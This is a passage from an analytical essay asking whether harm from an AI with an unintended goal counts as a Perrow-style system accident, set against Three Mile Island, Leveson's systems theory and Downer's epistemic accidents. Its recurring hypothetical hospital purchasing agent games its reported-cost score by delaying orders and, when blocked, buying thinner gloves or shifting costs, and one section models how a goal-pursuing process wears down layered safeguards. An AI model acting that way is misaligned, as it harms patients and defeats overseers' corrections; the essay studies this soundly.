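But bursting defeats the controller's purpose, which is steadiness, while the purchasing agent's inner workings serve its goal very well. Unplanned interactions among parts can evidently produce either erratic or consistent behaviour. These interactions may explain why the makers didn't foresee the wrong goal, but they also occur when a network does exactly what its makers want. Bianchi and colleagues mention a program that translated "Good morning" as "Attack them", which got an innocent man into trouble. If the complexity inside a network were enough to make its harmful outputs system accidents, that single mistranslation would count as one just as much as years of steadily pursuing the wrong goal.

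### Several agents as the system

A hypothetical incident report, posted online to test how people use the word "misaligned", describes a navigation app whose developers had recently made four changes. They gave the app a slight preference for routes with fewer turns, added collisions reported by users and on social media to its traffic model, made it steer drivers away from expected congestion more aggressively, and shortened the list of alternative routes. Most users liked the changes individually, and the developers' tests looked good.

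One January day, seven collisions happened within half an hour on an icy road leading away from a ski resort. The app diverted drivers to a county road that was about 19 miles shorter than the next best route. To avoid overfilling that road, the app had a limit based on its listed capacity of 400 vehicles an hour, but it applied the limit to each collision separately, so seven collisions allowed 2,800. Nobody was monitoring the total. The county road also had no mobile reception, so the app could not detect the traffic jam and kept sending more cars. Over two hours it diverted 5,000 vehicles, which produced a 14-mile jam and left hundreds of people stranded in the snow overnight.

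I think Perrow would readily have called this a system accident. The limit, the missing total and the gap in reception were separate weaknesses that combined in a way the developers had not expected, and the cars were already on the road by the time anybody understood the problem. Each of the seven diversions was acceptable by itself, much as seven agents might each behave acceptably.

"Misaligned" seems the wrong word for the app. It was optimizing to get drivers home quickly, which is what the developers wanted, and it failed badly. With an accurate count of the cars on the county road, it would have stopped sending them there. The purchasing agent, by contrast, would keep delaying orders even with perfect information about every shelf in the hospital, because its goal does not depend on what is on them. The company's failure to test its changes together or watch the total reflects on how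 carefully the developers worked. If we called the company misaligned for that, the word would cover nearly any bug that better testing would have caught.

The same pattern can occur among learned agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" as a risk, meaning that agents are so close and so similar that bad behaviour spreads quickly among them. This differs somewhat from Perrow's tight coupling, which is a lack of slack. Suppose that six hospitals use copies of a well-made purchasing agent that orders when prices fall and always keeps a sensible reserve. When the price of saline falls, all six copies order at once, and together they order more than the supplier has. Each copy has done what its hospital wanted. Whether any patient suffers depends on coupling in Perrow's sense, that is, on how much stock the supplier and the hospitals hold.

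*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that a group of models can fail because of feedback, the pattern of connections and collective incentives, even if each model is perfectly aligned on its own. There is modest evidence that well-behaved agents can clash. Williams and Yampolskiy looked through 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and mention programs that kept making competing edits to Wikipedia, each carrying out its creator's wishes. But if every agent is aligned, misaligned optimization is not part of the explanation. The hypothesis therefore gives good reason to think that AI systems can have system accidents, but little reason to think that misaligned optimization is one.

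Both answers might be right when a group of agents settles into a steady pattern that nobody gave it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* reports experiments in which many agents derived from the same language model played a naming game and developed shared conventions. If a group of selling agents instead settled into keeping prices high, and returned to high prices whenever a customer or regulator interfered, the group would behave as though it had a goal, although no single agent had been given a goal that its maker regretted. An investigator could accurately describe the group either as one component with a wrong goal or as many components whose interactions went wrong. The naming game is only weak evidence that this could happen, since agreeing on names is very different from defending a price.

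### Where writers on AI put the wrong goal

People who apply Perrow to AI often predict that system accidents will happen. Bianchi and colleagues think they are "only a matter of time", although in 2023 they judged that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. Maas finds it plausible that many AI applications are even more susceptible than nuclear power or aviation, partly because they can act faster than a person can intervene. Neither argument depends on an AI having a goal its makers did not intend. Bianchi and colleagues mostly describe errors and unlucky connections, such as children ordering toys through a voice assistant without their parents realizing. Maas discusses conflicting objectives, but they belong to the people who train and operate the AI. For instance, a developer close to a deadline may find it inconvenient to report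 an anomaly that seems insignificant.

Williams and Yampolskiy cover wrong goals on a separate scale from the risk of a system accident. They estimate that risk from coupling and the complexity of interactions, and rate the AI itself for its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape and how human it appears. Reward hacking appears on the scale for goals. They give a robot vacuum cleaner a medium risk of system accidents for its movements around a home, because small changes in a room can greatly alter its path, but the lowest rating on every scale for the AI itself.

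*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) divides the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It describes organizational risks as accidental and the risk from rogue AIs as internal, which puts accidents in complex organizations and AI systems with wrong goals in separate categories. But its discussion of the AI race connects the two. Companies copy and build on the systems that do best, and a system that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so competition could favour the less scrupulous system. In that case the surroundings would have helped to produce the wrong goal, rather than only failing to stop it. This supports the wide reading better than a silent monitor does.

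Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, refer to Perrow when they discuss AI that serves several parties or involves several systems. They separately discuss the deployment of misaligned AI too powerful for people to stop. They list several ways this could happen, including developers failing to coordinate, failing to recognize that the system is misaligned, and releasing it involuntarily. Those are failures around the component, the kind relevant to the wide reading. But the list also includes voluntary deployment, in which somebody releases the system on purpose, and this can happen without any safeguard failing.

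*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses Perrow to explain organizational failure and puts harm that an AI causes through its own decisions under a separate heading, though it allows that its categories overlap. It comes closest to joining the two when it calls unintended harm "accidental" even if no component has malfunctioned, and when it lists the barriers that would have to fail before a catastrophe: alignment first, then evaluation, containment, governance and intervention. The hospital's story follows the same pattern. But the paper stresses that evidence for one step does not establish the next, so anyone who calls the whole sequence a system accident still has to show how the failures affected one another.

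These works largely agree in distinguishing Perrow's accidents from wrong goals, but I would not put much weight on the agreement. They mostly classify dangers so that people can deal with them, and a writer can put misaligned AI in its own category without asking whether it meets Perrow's definition.

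## How does harm from pursuing a goal differ from harm by coincidence?

Besides convenience, another reason to put AI systems with wrong goals in their own category is that they may do harm through a different causal pattern. A system accident depends on a particular combination of conditions and usually doesn't happen if one of them is missing. A component that pursues a goal can often reach the same end another way. If so, Perrow's definition leaves out something important about the purchasing agent, even where its wording can be stretched to fit.

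### When everything has to come together

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that system accidents are rare because "everything must come together in just the right way" to produce a serious accident. He thought the same was true of catastrophes in general, and cited chemical plants as evidence. Hundreds of plants as dangerous as the one at Bhopal had run for decades, but only Bhopal had a disaster on that scale, which by his figures killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because the other conditions were missing: the right wind, people living nearby in houses that the gas could enter, no warning and a poor emergency response.

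This kind of luck can be ordinary. A vapour cloud that could have wiped out a Florida suburb formed at night, when there were no cars or trucks around to ignite it. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were there and most of the townspeople were out shopping. The hour and the traffic did not depend on the state of the plant, so a leak did not make a spark any more likely.

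"Coincidence" here means harm that occurs when conditions combine although nothing in the system tends toward the result. Failures inside a plant can fit this definition even when they are not independent. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the pumps because a stuck valve and a misleading light had produced readings they had been trained to act on. Once the valve stuck, the later steps were far from random. But nothing at the plant was working toward a melted core, and the operators were trying to prevent one.

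### Reaching the same end another way

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of end states from any of a much larger set of starting states, and continues to do so when disturbed. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at the same answer, though perhaps after more steps. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. A table of moving billiard balls is not an optimizing system, because if somebody moves one ball, they all come to rest somewhere else.

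Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, but a barrier halfway down will stop it. A capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom lifts it over the barrier. Flint calls the valley with the robot more robust because it can absorb more kinds of disturbance. The valley is also fragile in a new way, since a tiny change to the robot's code might disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

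Philosophers had described a similar pattern decades earlier, when they tried to say what it means for a living thing to have a goal without assuming that it has thoughts. Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, argued that goal-directedness comes from how a system's parts work together. As Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Nagel looked for two properties. Plasticity means the system can reach its goal by different pathways and from several starting points. Persistence means it adjusts internally to stay on course despite outside disturbances. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 percent.

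Nagel added a requirement meant to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, since simple physical law explains where it ends up. Flint includes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. The two accounts agree about the robot but disagree about objects that settle under gravity, and this difference matters for processes that keep going without any goal, discussed later.

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) developed numerical measures of persistence and plasticity. In their example, noise from passing whales draws a homing torpedo off course, and it turns back toward its target ship once they have gone. To measure persistence, they calculate how much more often something moves toward its goal after a disturbance than it would by chance, since even a randomly moving object sometimes heads the right way. To measure plasticity, they calculate how much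 the path lengthens as the starting point gets farther from the goal, and compare this with the increase for a straight path. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming toward a chemical and to a person following a gradient of heat, and concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

The purchasing agent has both of Nagel's properties. If a ward insists on an expensive urgent order in the last week of a reporting period, the reported cost goes up, and the agent holds back more of the other orders to bring it down again. If the hospital prevents this, the agent lowers the reported cost another way, such as by buying thinner gloves.

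### Removing one condition

These accounts suggest a test. An investigator lists the conditions that contributed to a past harm, then imagines removing each one separately and works out whether the harm would still occur. Everything else stays as it was, including the ability of people and machines to respond. The harm should disappear in most of these trials if it came about by coincidence, and still occur in most of them if something in the system was pursuing a goal that brings it about.

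Three Mile Island largely fits Perrow's theory. The operators had cut the flow of emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that if they had left it alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open. If the relief valve had closed, there would have been no leak through it to manage. The effect of the closed valves on the emergency pumps is less certain. Somebody found them after eight minutes, while coolant drained for over two hours, so opening them earlier might have made much less difference.

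The earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant is close to a real-world version of this test. The same kind of valve stuck open as at Three Mile Island, and the operators made the same mistake with the pumps. But the plant was running at only 9 percent of full power, and after about 20 minutes somebody closed a second valve that blocked the leak. The Commission reported no serious consequences. Both the power level and the duration of the leak differed from Three Mile Island, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote that at full power it was quite possible, and perhaps probable, that part of the core would have been uncovered.

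A condition can pass the test without being the one that most needs fixing. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that keeping the emergency cooling on would have left only a "relatively insignificant incident", but said that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes". It then discussed what had confused the operators, a more sympathetic treatment than Perrow's criticism of the Commission suggests.

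Applying the test to the purchasing agent shows that fixing the failures around it, such as the silent monitor, would have left the orders just as late. If the hospital bans late orders, the agent buys thinner gloves. If it also sets a minimum quality for gloves, the agent may move some of its costs into another department's budget, or choose a cheaper supplier who often fails to deliver. But if the makers replace the goal itself, the agent has no reason to do any of these things.

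Whether a ban on late orders prevents the harm depends on how one describes the harm. The ban prevents "the wards ran out of saline because of late orders" but not "patients got worse care so that the accounts would look better". The wider description seems fair because the same aim produces both the late orders and the thin gloves, so a hospital that fixed only the late orders would not have solved its problem.

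The timing of removing a condition also matters. If the hospital had charged supplies to the period in which they were used before it trained the agent, the agent might never have learned to wait. If the hospital makes the same change after training, the agent keeps its goal and treats the new accounting as another obstacle.

### Two illustrations

Two invented cases can put numbers on the contrast. They are only illustrations and do not estimate any real risk.

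Suppose a harm requires three safeguards to lapse on the same day. Each one lapses on one day in 100, independently of the others and of earlier days, and staff repair every lapse by the next morning. The chance of the harm on any given day is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million, so the average wait is a million days, or about 2,700 years.

Now suppose that a process has to get past the same three safeguards in order, can pass at most one a day, and keeps its place once it has passed one. It waits an average of 100 days for each, so it takes an average of 300 days to get past all three. The safeguards are as reliable as before, so the difference comes entirely from the progress the process keeps between lapses. If somebody found it every 30 days and sent it back to the start, the average time to get past all three would rise to roughly 9,000 days, or about 25 years.

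As another illustration, suppose an agent has 20 routes to its goal, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being open. The agent checks them all and needs only one. The probability that every route is closed is 0.95 to the 20th power, about 35.8 percent, so the agent finds an open route 64.2 percent of the time. If its makers permanently close one route, that figure falls only to 62.3 percent.

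| Routes left | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|
| 20 | 64.2% |
| 19 | 62.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

The makers would have to close 13 of the 20 routes to halve the original risk. But when a coincidence causes harm only if several links all occur, preventing any one of them brings the risk of that harm to zero, however likely the others are.

The same arithmetic would apply to a building with 20 faulty appliances, each with a 5 percent chance of starting a fire, so having many routes is not enough to distinguish an agent from a collection of hazards. The agent differs because it searches. By checking all 20 routes, it succeeds 64.2 percent of the time, while trying one route at random would succeed only 5 percent of the time.

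### Telling a goal from a habit

So far the agent's goal has been given as part of the example. In practice, people would have to infer the goal from what the agent does, and more than one explanation may fit. We would expect late orders at the end of every period from an agent that pursues low reported cost, but also from one with a fixed habit of holding orders in the last week of a period, whatever this does to the accounts. The wards suffer equally in both cases, but a ban on late orders would end the harm only if the agent has just the habit.

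Okasha writes that attempts to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone have arguably failed, mainly because the same behaviour is compatible with many different goals. He thinks it more promising to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. In one of his examples, Portia spiders seem to study the terrain before making long detours to reach their prey, even when they have to lose sight of it on the way. But experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about whether horizontal lines are in view.

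Okasha also describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for deciding whether an animal's action is goal-directed. The first is that the animal stops the action when the reward becomes unattractive. If a rat has learned to press a lever for a reward and keeps pressing after an experimenter makes the reward unattractive, the pressing is a habit. The second is that the animal can learn when the reward comes to depend on a different action. Okasha finds the second criterion too demanding as a general standard for animals, but it suits this case well because the question is what the agent does when its usual method stops working. The hospital could change the accounts so that late ordering no longer lowers the reported cost. Continued late ordering would suggest a habit, while a switch to buying thinner gloves would suggest that the agent was pursuing the goal.

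*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal measure of an agent's goal-directedness toward a candidate goal. For each achievable level of success at the goal, one finds the pattern of choices that reaches that level on average but is otherwise as random as possible, so the only assumption about the agent is how well it does at the goal. The agent's score is how accurately the best of these patterns predicts its actual choices.

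For example, suppose that in the last week of each period the agent either places an order or holds it, and that it holds 95 percent of orders. The candidate goal is low reported cost, and the best matching pattern also holds orders 95 percent of the time. The agent scores about 0.71 bits per decision, measured as improvement over a coin toss. An agent that chose at random would score 0, and one that always held its orders would score 1. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al.) uses an unsigned version of the measure for simplicity, so an agent that reliably raised the reported cost would score as well as one that reliably lowered it.

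A goal and a habit would both lead to late orders in an ordinary month, so a high score in such a month does not distinguish them. They lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines standard tests of an agent's ability with controlled changes to its environment and tasks that contain several goals. It also uses probes, which read information from a network's internal activity, to check whether goal-relevant information is present before and after the model reasons. This is close to what Okasha recommends, although finding such information does not by itself show that it causes the behaviour. Whether today's AI systems pursue anything coherently enough for the removal test to apply is a further empirical question.

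### Where the contrast weakens

Like an accident, an agent needs weak safeguards to cause harm. The last row of the table shows this, since an agent with no open route does no harm. A purchasing agent that could only choose between two equally good suppliers would never leave a ward short, whatever its goal. But an agent can use a wider range of weaknesses. The core at Three Mile Island was damaged because particular things went wrong, whereas the purchasing agent needs only some weakness within its reach. Perrow thought that nothing people build is perfect, so there will usually be one. An extra safeguard can therefore help much less against an agent that searches for weaknesses than against a coincidence.

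Robustness also comes in degrees, and so does the contrast between the two kinds of harm. Lee and McShea decline to name a level of persistence or plasticity above which something counts as goal-directed. In the illustration, closing one route removes nearly half the chance of success for an agent with two routes and all of it for an agent with one. On the removal test, harm from an agent that has only one option, or that gives up when it meets an obstacle, is as easy to prevent as a coincidence, even though the agent has a goal. Okasha notes that people also sometimes change or abandon their goals when an action fails.

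An agent can also have one of these properties without the other. It might be very good at undoing corrections to individual orders but have no way to lower the reported cost except by delaying orders. A nurse who expedited orders one at a time would never catch up with it, but a single rule against late orders would stop it completely. The people around such an agent could easily overestimate how hard it is to control.

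The calculation with three safeguards is open to a different objection, because processes without a goal can also keep their progress. Corrosion that has eaten through one coating does not have to start again at the next. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, oil collected in the pump room until there was enough to leak past a seal into the engine room. Similarly, if nobody repairs lapsed safeguards, the three lapses no longer have to happen on the same day, and all three safeguards will be down after an average of about 183 days. That is quicker than the 300 days for the process that must pass them in order, and it requires no agent. Some real accidents fall between lapses that must coincide on one day and lapses that are never repaired. At Three Mile Island, the emergency valves had been closed for two days before anything else went wrong.

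Processes without goals can also reach the same result by other routes. An epidemic spreads through the remaining contacts after a school closes, and water held back at one weak point in a levee may break through at another. Flint's example is a tree, which will sprout a new trunk after somebody cuts it down, although no part of it is "doing" the optimizing. The removal test therefore detects robustness, not misalignment. It can distinguish the purchasing agent from a coincidence, but to distinguish the agent from a flood we have to know that training produced the agent's tendency and that its makers intended something else. Such a flood is also a poor example of a system accident, since engineers can usually follow its course, as they can with a dam.

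The hardest reply comes from Perrow's own theory, which claims that a system like Three Mile Island has so many possible unlucky combinations that one of them will happen eventually. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reached a related conclusion about the industry. It said that, given a 1974 federal estimate of how likely such accidents were, people should have expected one like this within the more than 400 reactor-years that American plants had operated. Removing one condition would have prevented the accident of March 28, but perhaps not the next one. If we describe the harm as "a serious accident at some plant", it would still happen if almost any single condition were removed, just as the purchasing agent's harm would.

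This reply shows that a complex industry can cause harm as reliably as a component with a wrong goal, but not that the harm comes about in the same way. The next accident at a nuclear plant would be a separate coincidence, perhaps involving different equipment, and preventing the first would not usually make it more likely. By contrast, when the hospital bans late orders, the thin gloves arrive because of the ban. In Perrow's cases, a remedy can also create a new danger, as the instruction to leave the pumps on did within months of Three Mile Island. But that instruction could as easily have made other plants safer, whereas the purchasing agent's response to a remedy will nearly always lower the reported cost.

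## Do other accident theories fit a case in which nothing broke?

Perrow's system accident requires several interacting failures, and the purchasing agent alone probably has only one, a goal that its makers did not intend. Other accounts of accidents require less. Perrow's own category of component failure accidents can involve just one faulty part. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does not require any part to fail. John Downer, who studies how people judge the safety of technology, requires only that a reasonable belief turned out to be false.

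### One faulty part

Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that when a dam gives way, "a component simply failed". Someone could describe the hospital's shortages the same way, with the learned component as the faulty part.

The harm also recurs at the end of every reporting period, which suits this category. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, reasons that a particular system accident should almost never happen twice, because it depends on a rare combination. Even if the plant at Three Mile Island ran unaltered for ten thousand years, he suggests, the same valves, lights and tag might never combine in the same way again. He therefore disputes one of Perrow's examples, the DC-10 airliner's cargo-door accidents, and counts them as component failure accidents because the door's flawed latch was a single point of failure. The agent's shortages also come from a single source.

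But a component failure accident has to follow a sequence that people anticipated. Hospital managers expect late orders to empty the shelves. People have a much vaguer idea of the earlier step, in which training gives the agent a goal that makes it order late. A dam engineer can list the ways dams fail and knows what a seeping foundation looks like, whereas the agent's makers know only that it may raise its score in some way they won't like.

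It would be too strict to demand that they foresee the details. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent everything. General foresight can be enough to act on. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that people can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink a ship. A hospital could likewise anticipate a saline shortage and keep a reserve against late deliveries without foreseeing why they would be late.

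The comparison with lifeboats is limited because a leak in the hull does not damage the lifeboats, whereas an agent that pursues low reported cost may let the reserve run down, since refilling it costs money. Makers who did not foresee the agent's goal are unlikely to foresee this either. So general foresight covers the harm better than it covers how the harm comes about. That is probably enough to call the shortages a component failure accident, because buying supplies is a familiar task.

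Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that anticipation is the only difference between Perrow's two types of accident as he defined them. An accident's type therefore depends on what people knew. If a second hospital bought the same agent after reading about the first one's shortages, its own shortages would be component failure accidents, whatever type the first hospital's had been. An accident with a single failure and an unforeseen course doesn't clearly fit either type, except under Perrow's 1981 wording, which allowed a system accident to have a single source.

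Perrow also gave a reason to be careful about blaming the component. He complained that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, and that nobody looks at the plants that had both conditions and no accident. If nine other hospitals scored their agents on reported cost and never ran short, the wrong goal alone would not explain the shortage at the tenth. Perhaps the others kept more stock. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes a related objection to treating a large AI model as one component, because doing so lumps together a vast number of parts, inputs and human choices.

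### When every part does its job

Leveson and her colleagues start by distinguishing reliability from safety. A component is more reliable the more likely it is to meet its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A system is safe if it is free from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product year after year while poisoning its neighbours is therefore reliable but unsafe.

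Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When it deployed its landing legs during its descent to Mars, the movement produced spurious signals in a sensor. This noise was normal, and engineers expected it, but the people who wrote the onboard software had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed. The software shut down the engines while the lander was still above the surface, and the lander crashed. The legs, the engines and the software all met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the legs and the software would affect each other.

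Nothing malfunctioned at the hospital either. The lander's software had a sensible aim, to cut the engines on landing, but it received a wrong signal about the lander's position. A correct signal would have saved the spacecraft. The hospital's agent has accurate information about what lowers the reported cost, so the problem is its aim.

Leveson's own theory, STAMP, treats accidents as failures of control. In her view, safety belongs to the plant as a whole and can't be judged from a single valve. A safe system keeps the behaviour of its parts within certain constraints, such as never having the power on while the access door is open. Regulators, managers, engineers, operators and automatic devices form a hierarchy in which each level imposes constraints on the one below and receives reports on how well they are being met. Every controller, human or machine, also relies on a model of what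 it controls, and accidents often happen when that model is no longer accurate. For example, a health minister who has received no reports of bad water may believe that a town's supply is better than it is.

This theory accounts for every part of the hospital's story. The constraint is that no ward may run out of essential supplies. Nobody built it into the score, so training didn't enforce it. The nurses who borrowed from one another sent no reports upward, so the managers, like the minister, had a false picture of the wards. The makers wrongly believed that the agent was looking for better prices. The analysis doesn't need to settle whether recording purchases by order date was a "failure", a question that Perrow's definition makes both important and very hard to answer.

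Leveson and colleagues use the same ideas to criticize Perrow. Because he defined accidents by failures and by damage to the system, an event that killed hundreds of people without damaging any part of the system would not count as one. They also think his chart makes bad predictions. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the corner where accidents should be most likely, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners have a remarkably low accident rate. Mining and much of manufacturing are lower on the chart and have worse records. Leveson and colleagues attribute this to Perrow classifying whole industries, even though engineers can build tightly or loosely coupled versions of the same kind of system. He placed space missions among the tightly coupled systems, but they say spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow conceded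 in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents.

They also object to Perrow's pessimism. He argued that safeguards add complexity and so make system accidents more likely. They agree that this is true of redundancy, meaning duplicate parts and backups. On the space shuttle Challenger, the failure of one rubber seal led to the failure of its backup, and confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch. But engineers can also make a system safer by removing a hazard, loosening the connections between parts, or shaping plugs so that nobody can join the wrong wires.

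Perrow answered some of this criticism before it was made, in his encyclopedia entry. He held that most accidents are component failures, so an industry's overall accident record is a poor test of his claim about system accidents. His chart puts chemical plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems, while Leveson and colleagues cite chemical plant accidents as evidence that he underrated the risk of manufacturing. He also did not see redundancy as the only remedy, and recommended that societies abandon the most dangerous systems, shrink them, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Downer's more general defence is that the normal accident is an ideal type, which can be useful even if people disagree about which cases belong to it.

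These answers protect the theory but make it harder to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that the absence of normal accidents in the past never rules out a future one. If a good safety record isn't evidence against Perrow's theory, it is hard to see what record would be.

Leveson's theory is also hard to contradict because it is so broad. It holds that accidents occur when component failures, outside disturbances or harmful interactions among parts are not adequately controlled, and few accidents fall outside that description. It covers Three Mile Island, the navigation app in the snow and the purchasing agent. Suppose two hospitals have agents that order late, one out of a fixed habit and the other to keep its reported cost low. An analysis based on Leveson's theory could find the same violated constraint and the same missing reports at both hospitals, although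 a ban on late orders would fix only the agent with the habit.

A defender could answer that a competent analyst would have written the constraint about supplies on the wards, not order dates, and would have rechecked it as the system changed. Leveson and colleagues do insist that controls need this kind of attention. They say that complex systems often migrate slowly toward danger until a small deviation is enough to cause a catastrophe, and that if one event had not triggered the loss, another would have. The removal test is designed to detect something very close to this. So the theory can account for robust harm, but it does not distinguish harm that a component pursues from harm that a system drifts into. This breadth is useful in a method for finding weak controls, which should work on any system. It also means that we learn little about wrong goals in particular from the theory's good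 fit with the purchasing agent.

*Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies Leveson's approach to AI, treats a real case in which nothing broke as one of people perceiving risk poorly. A machine learning model that helped to allocate care to high-risk patients used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because of structural inequalities in the United States, Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias, but they did not see that their choice of measure concealed it. A diagnosis of poor risk perception would also fit the makers of the purchasing agent, who chose a convenient figure for cost and did not see what it hid.

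### A reasonable belief that was false

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 had climbed to 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death. The pilots landed on Maui with the first-class passengers strapped into their seats in the open air.

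Boeing had designed the fuselage to fail gently. Strips called tear straps divided the metal skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, so that a single panel would flap open and release the pressure. The design also tolerated a crack of up to 40 inches across two panels. Engineers knew that tiny cracks form around rivets as the metal ages, but they believed that none could grow from an invisible size to 40 inches between inspections. On Flight 243, many tiny cracks along a line of rivets joined into one long crack almost at once.

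To test its beliefs, Boeing drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage, imitating debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as planned. Its engineers also pressurized and depressurized a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, and found no major cracks. But that half-section was new, properly glued and tested in a dry laboratory. The aircraft on Flight 243 dated from 1969 and had flown in warm, salty air. The glue between its metal sheets had not bonded properly, so salt water got into the gaps, corroded the metal and put stress on the rivets.

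Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a false engineering assumption that people had good reasons to hold. In Perrow's terms it was a component failure accident, since a single structure failed from a known cause, metal fatigue. Perrow held that people could prevent such accidents. Downer disagrees, because no test reproduces the world completely, and engineers have to rely on the theories they are testing to decide which conditions to include. Downer's *Rational Accidents* makes a similar argument about nuclear reactors and deep-sea drilling platforms, in which undetectable errors can survive even the most rigorous assessment.

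He expects epistemic accidents to be most common in innovative designs and to recur until somebody understands the cause. In 1954 metal fatigue brought down a Comet airliner. Its square windows had concentrated stress at their corners, but investigators could not work this out from the wreck, which lay under water. Four months later the same problem brought down a second Comet. Aircraft have had oval windows ever since.

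According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 737-200*, the National Transportation Safety Board determined that the probable cause of the Flight 243 accident was the airline's maintenance programme, which had failed to detect significant damage to the fuselage. Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that experts could look at the cracks without recognizing a warning because they did not yet know what such cracks could do. The dispute is partly about what people could reasonably have believed at the time, and the purchasing agent case raises the same question.

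The purchasing program's makers believed that lower reported cost meant lower real cost. The purchasing records seemed to support this, but an accountant could have warned them that costs might only be postponed. Their mistake may be closer to the one that let a door plug break free from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* treats that mistake as simple and preventable. The maze program is a better candidate for an epistemic accident. It reached the exit in every training maze, and all the evidence its makers had was consistent with their belief that it had learned to find the exit. They could have discovered their mistake only by moving the green sign, which they had no particular reason to do.

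The makers of the maze program and Boeing's engineers made much the same error. Both tested under conditions that differed from real use in a way they did not think mattered. But training also weakens the evidence from tests, which does not happen with metal. The alloy in the fuselage had its properties before anybody tested it, whereas a training procedure adjusts a learned component until it scores well. A good result on a similar measure therefore shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the component has the intended goal. Makers who understand this have less excuse for trusting the result.

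Lessons from a misaligned agent also carry over less well to its successors. Engineers could apply the lessons of Flight 243 to other ageing 737s, and Downer reports that no similar accident has happened since. If the makers of the purchasing agent correct the score and train a new agent, it may learn a different unintended goal, which they will have to discover separately. Downer notes that aircraft manufacturers were slow to give up aluminium, partly because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how it behaves. AI developers often replace a model within months, so by his reasoning they should expect to hold many false beliefs about their systems.

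But Downer's category depends on what the makers knew, which does not affect the agent's behaviour. Once the finance director understands why the orders are late and keeps the agent anyway, the hospital no longer holds a false belief. Further saline shortages would then not be epistemic accidents, though they would be just as severe.

### Where a goal would fit

| Account | What it counts as the cause | Fit with the purchasing agent | What it leaves out |
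|---|---|---|---|
| Component failure accident | A faulty part and a foreseen sequence | Good, because the task is familiar | Why the harm returns by another route after a repair |
| Leveson's systems theory | Controls that fail to keep behaviour within safe limits | Good, as it is for nearly any accident | The difference between a goal and a habit |
| Epistemic accident | A false belief that people had good reasons to hold | Doubtful, though good for the maze program | Harm that continues after people correct the belief |

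These accounts describe people and organizations as pursuing goals, but none treats a part of a system as able to do so. In explaining why preventable accidents still happen, Perrow described a large reinsurance company that collected premiums in many countries and found that it made more money by moving them between currencies. It hired more traders, cut the number of property inspectors, and encouraged the inspectors to sign up overly risky properties so that it would have more premiums to trade. Losses from fires and explosions rose, but the trading gains more than covered them. The company did very well by its own measure while the public bore the harm, much as the agent's figures look excellent while the wards run short.

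Leveson and her colleagues describe similar cases. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA managers said that safety came first, but the agency gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. Dulac and colleagues warn that employees may act "in a highly reliable manner to satisfy the non-safety goals" and compromise safety as they do so. The same description fits the purchasing agent in the hospital case.

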